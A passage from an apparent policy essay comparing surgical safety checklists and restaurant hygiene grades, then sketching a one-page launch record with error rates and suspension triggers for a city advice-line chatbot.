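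Only argument, not empirical evidence, supports setting triggers before launch. If an office decides in advance what error rate will make it suspend a chatbot, it can't quietly raise the limit after seeing disappointing results. It could still choose a limit so high that the chatbot would never reach it.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Not every simple check turns into a ritual. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm aloud, for example, who the patient is and whether any necessary antibiotics have been given.

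After the hospitals adopted the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so staff were doing more than filling in a form. But the study compared patients before and after adoption, without a control group or random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

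Ontario then tried something similar on a much larger scale, requiring hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reported compliance was never below 98% after June 2010.

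Compliance records can greatly overstate how much of a checklist staff complete. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video recordings of 45 operations in Copenhagen with the medical records, in which a nurse had ticked the checklist items on a computer. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the items, but the video showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. Even so, a manager who saw only the records would have been badly misled about how staff used the checklist.

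*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides of the debate over the evidence. Haynes and Gawande argued that results depend on how hospitals introduce the checklist. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported programme in Scotland. In South Carolina, they fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. England mandated the checklist early without such support, and hospitals there documented it very well but used it meaningfully only in some places.

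Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme already differ from those that aren't, and that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect on deaths. They added that the one published randomised study, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths.

Dutch figures that Urbach and colleagues cite show how strong this kind of selection can be. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death at one hospital were much lower for patients whose checklists staff fully completed, but 57% higher for patients whose checklists they did not complete. An unused checklist is unlikely to have caused that increase. More likely, staff skipped it in the most urgent cases.

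Checklists may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the 95% interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That interval rules out anything like the halving that Haynes's team reported. About 61% of the Ontario patients went home the same day, so many already faced little risk. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent benefits.

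Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals used some educational programme or special intervention. Haynes and colleagues provided much more: each hospital had a local leader, support from its management, a full-time data collector, a visit from the research team and information about its own weaknesses. An hour's lecture and this kind of programme might both count as "training" in a survey.

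### Restaurant hygiene grades

A restaurant grade resembles a safety dashboard more closely, because diners who can't inspect the kitchen rely on a letter in the window. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C in January 1998. That autumn, an official said food had become safer, but his only evidence was that grades had risen (Los Angeles Times, *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County*, 1998).

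In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie offered seemingly better evidence when they estimated that restaurant hygiene grading had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. The figure became a standard argument for simple public grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61% of the debates they identified over adopting such grades.

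Ho's team concluded that the evidence does not support the finding. Illness in Southern California was already falling after a large salmonella outbreak a few years earlier. When the team applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, it found the same apparent effect. The original model also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food-borne illness followed the same trend as other digestive disorders. When the team dropped that assumption and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the estimate changed from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 2%.

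In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019), Jin and Leslie maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants there too. Handan-Nader and Ho responded to this suggestion in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019). The suggestion seems implausible, because kitchens in places without the new policy would have had to improve about as much and as quickly as those in Los Angeles.

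New York City's restaurant grades have a better record. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, compared the city with the rest of the state before and after grading began. Salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, which would add up to about 24% over five years. The comparison can't rule out other changes in the city as the cause, but it is evidence that a simple public grade can accompany less illness.

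The form of the grade may matter too. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* linked letter grades to fewer outbreaks and numerical scores to more. The researchers suggest that letters are easier to understand. Another part of their analysis had too few survey responses to be reliable.

No display format can make a score useful if the score doesn't track the danger. Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004), in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks had the same average scores as the rest. None of the 12 violations inspectors cited most often was a critical hazard. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's score might have reflected the inspector more than the safety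 of the food.

### When a simple check works

The surgical checklist seems to work best where it makes people act while they can still prevent harm. A surgical team that finds it has forgotten antibiotics can give them before the first cut. An official who reads a safety grade after signing the contract has fewer options, so officials should do the launch check before they sign, or at least before the public can use the system.

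The more successful programmes also had local leaders and adapted the check to local work. They counted deaths and complications separately from completed forms, so the hospital could see if patients were no safer even when every form was complete. Ontario's public reports covered completion, which is much easier to improve than safety.

Restaurant owners may clean their kitchens to avoid a bad grade even if diners barely understand it, and surgical checklists can't work that way. Ho's team did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's separate findings that inspection scores rose and diners responded to the grades. A safety grade, like a security certificate, could push AI providers to improve without making any deployer a better judge. This would reduce harm only if the inspection measured something dangerous, which the Tennessee scores apparently did not.

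These conditions are inferences from a few programmes that differed in many ways. No study here varied them one at a time.

### A one-page record for an advice line

Suppose a city wants a chatbot for its public advice line, which receives 1,500 questions a month in English and 500 in Spanish. The vendor's dashboard shows a green tile with the words "96% safe". The figure comes from 1,000 test prompts, 40 of which drew harmful answers. The office tries the chatbot on 200 past questions, gives its staff the same questions, and replaces the tile with this record:

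| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Launch in English for three months. Staff answer all questions in Spanish. |
| Scope of the vendor's test | Single English prompts, without the city's instructions or documents. Measures harmful content, not errors about local law. |
| Vendor's overall result | 40 harmful answers in 1,000 (4%; 95% interval 3% to 5%) |
| Worst category | Legal and financial advice: 24 in 200 (12%; 8% to 17%) |
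| Not tested by the vendor | Spanish, follow-up questions, repeated attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Local trial in English | 6 seriously wrong answers in 120 (5%; 2% to 10%). Staff gave 8. |
| Local trial in Spanish | 12 seriously wrong answers in 80 (15%; 9% to 24%). Staff gave 4. |
| Expected serious errors a month if launched in both languages | English: 75 (35 to 157). Spanish: 75 (44 to 122). |
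| Case against launch, from the housing adviser | A tenant who gets the wrong eviction deadline could lose their home before anyone notices. |
| Suspend the chatbot if | A monthly check of 200 random answers finds 20 or more serious errors, or the vendor changes the model and nobody has repeated the trial. |
| Person responsible | Head of the advice service, who can switch it off without asking anyone |

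The tile reported the vendor's test accurately but left out the reason not to launch in Spanish: Spanish questions, a quarter of the total, would have produced about half of the serious errors. In English, the chatbot made slightly fewer serious errors than the staff, but the trial is too small to show that the chatbot is better. An official could use the record to justify a limited launch with continued checking.

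With this suspension limit, chance alone would trigger a suspension in fewer than one month in 100 if the true error rate stays at 5%. If the rate rises to 12%, the monthly check would catch it about five times in six. A lower limit would catch more problems but shut down a sound service more often. A single error with serious consequences should also prompt a review, whatever the monthly count.

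If two advisers each spend five minutes on each of the 200 trial answers, the trial takes about 33 hours. Checking 200 answers a month at three minutes each adds ten hours a month. That much time seems reasonable for a tool that gives advice about wages and evictions but excessive for one that tidies up meeting notes.

The record is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. A fair test would compare officials who saw the tile with officials who saw the record, using both fit and unfit systems. The record might do no better than the tile. Bogucka's card helped people write better emails, but the study did not show that their recommendations were right. A full page of figures could also make a bad decision look thorough.

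It could also turn into another form to fill in. A manager could guard against this by picking five of the 200 trial questions at random and asking to see the chatbot's answers and the advisers' notes.
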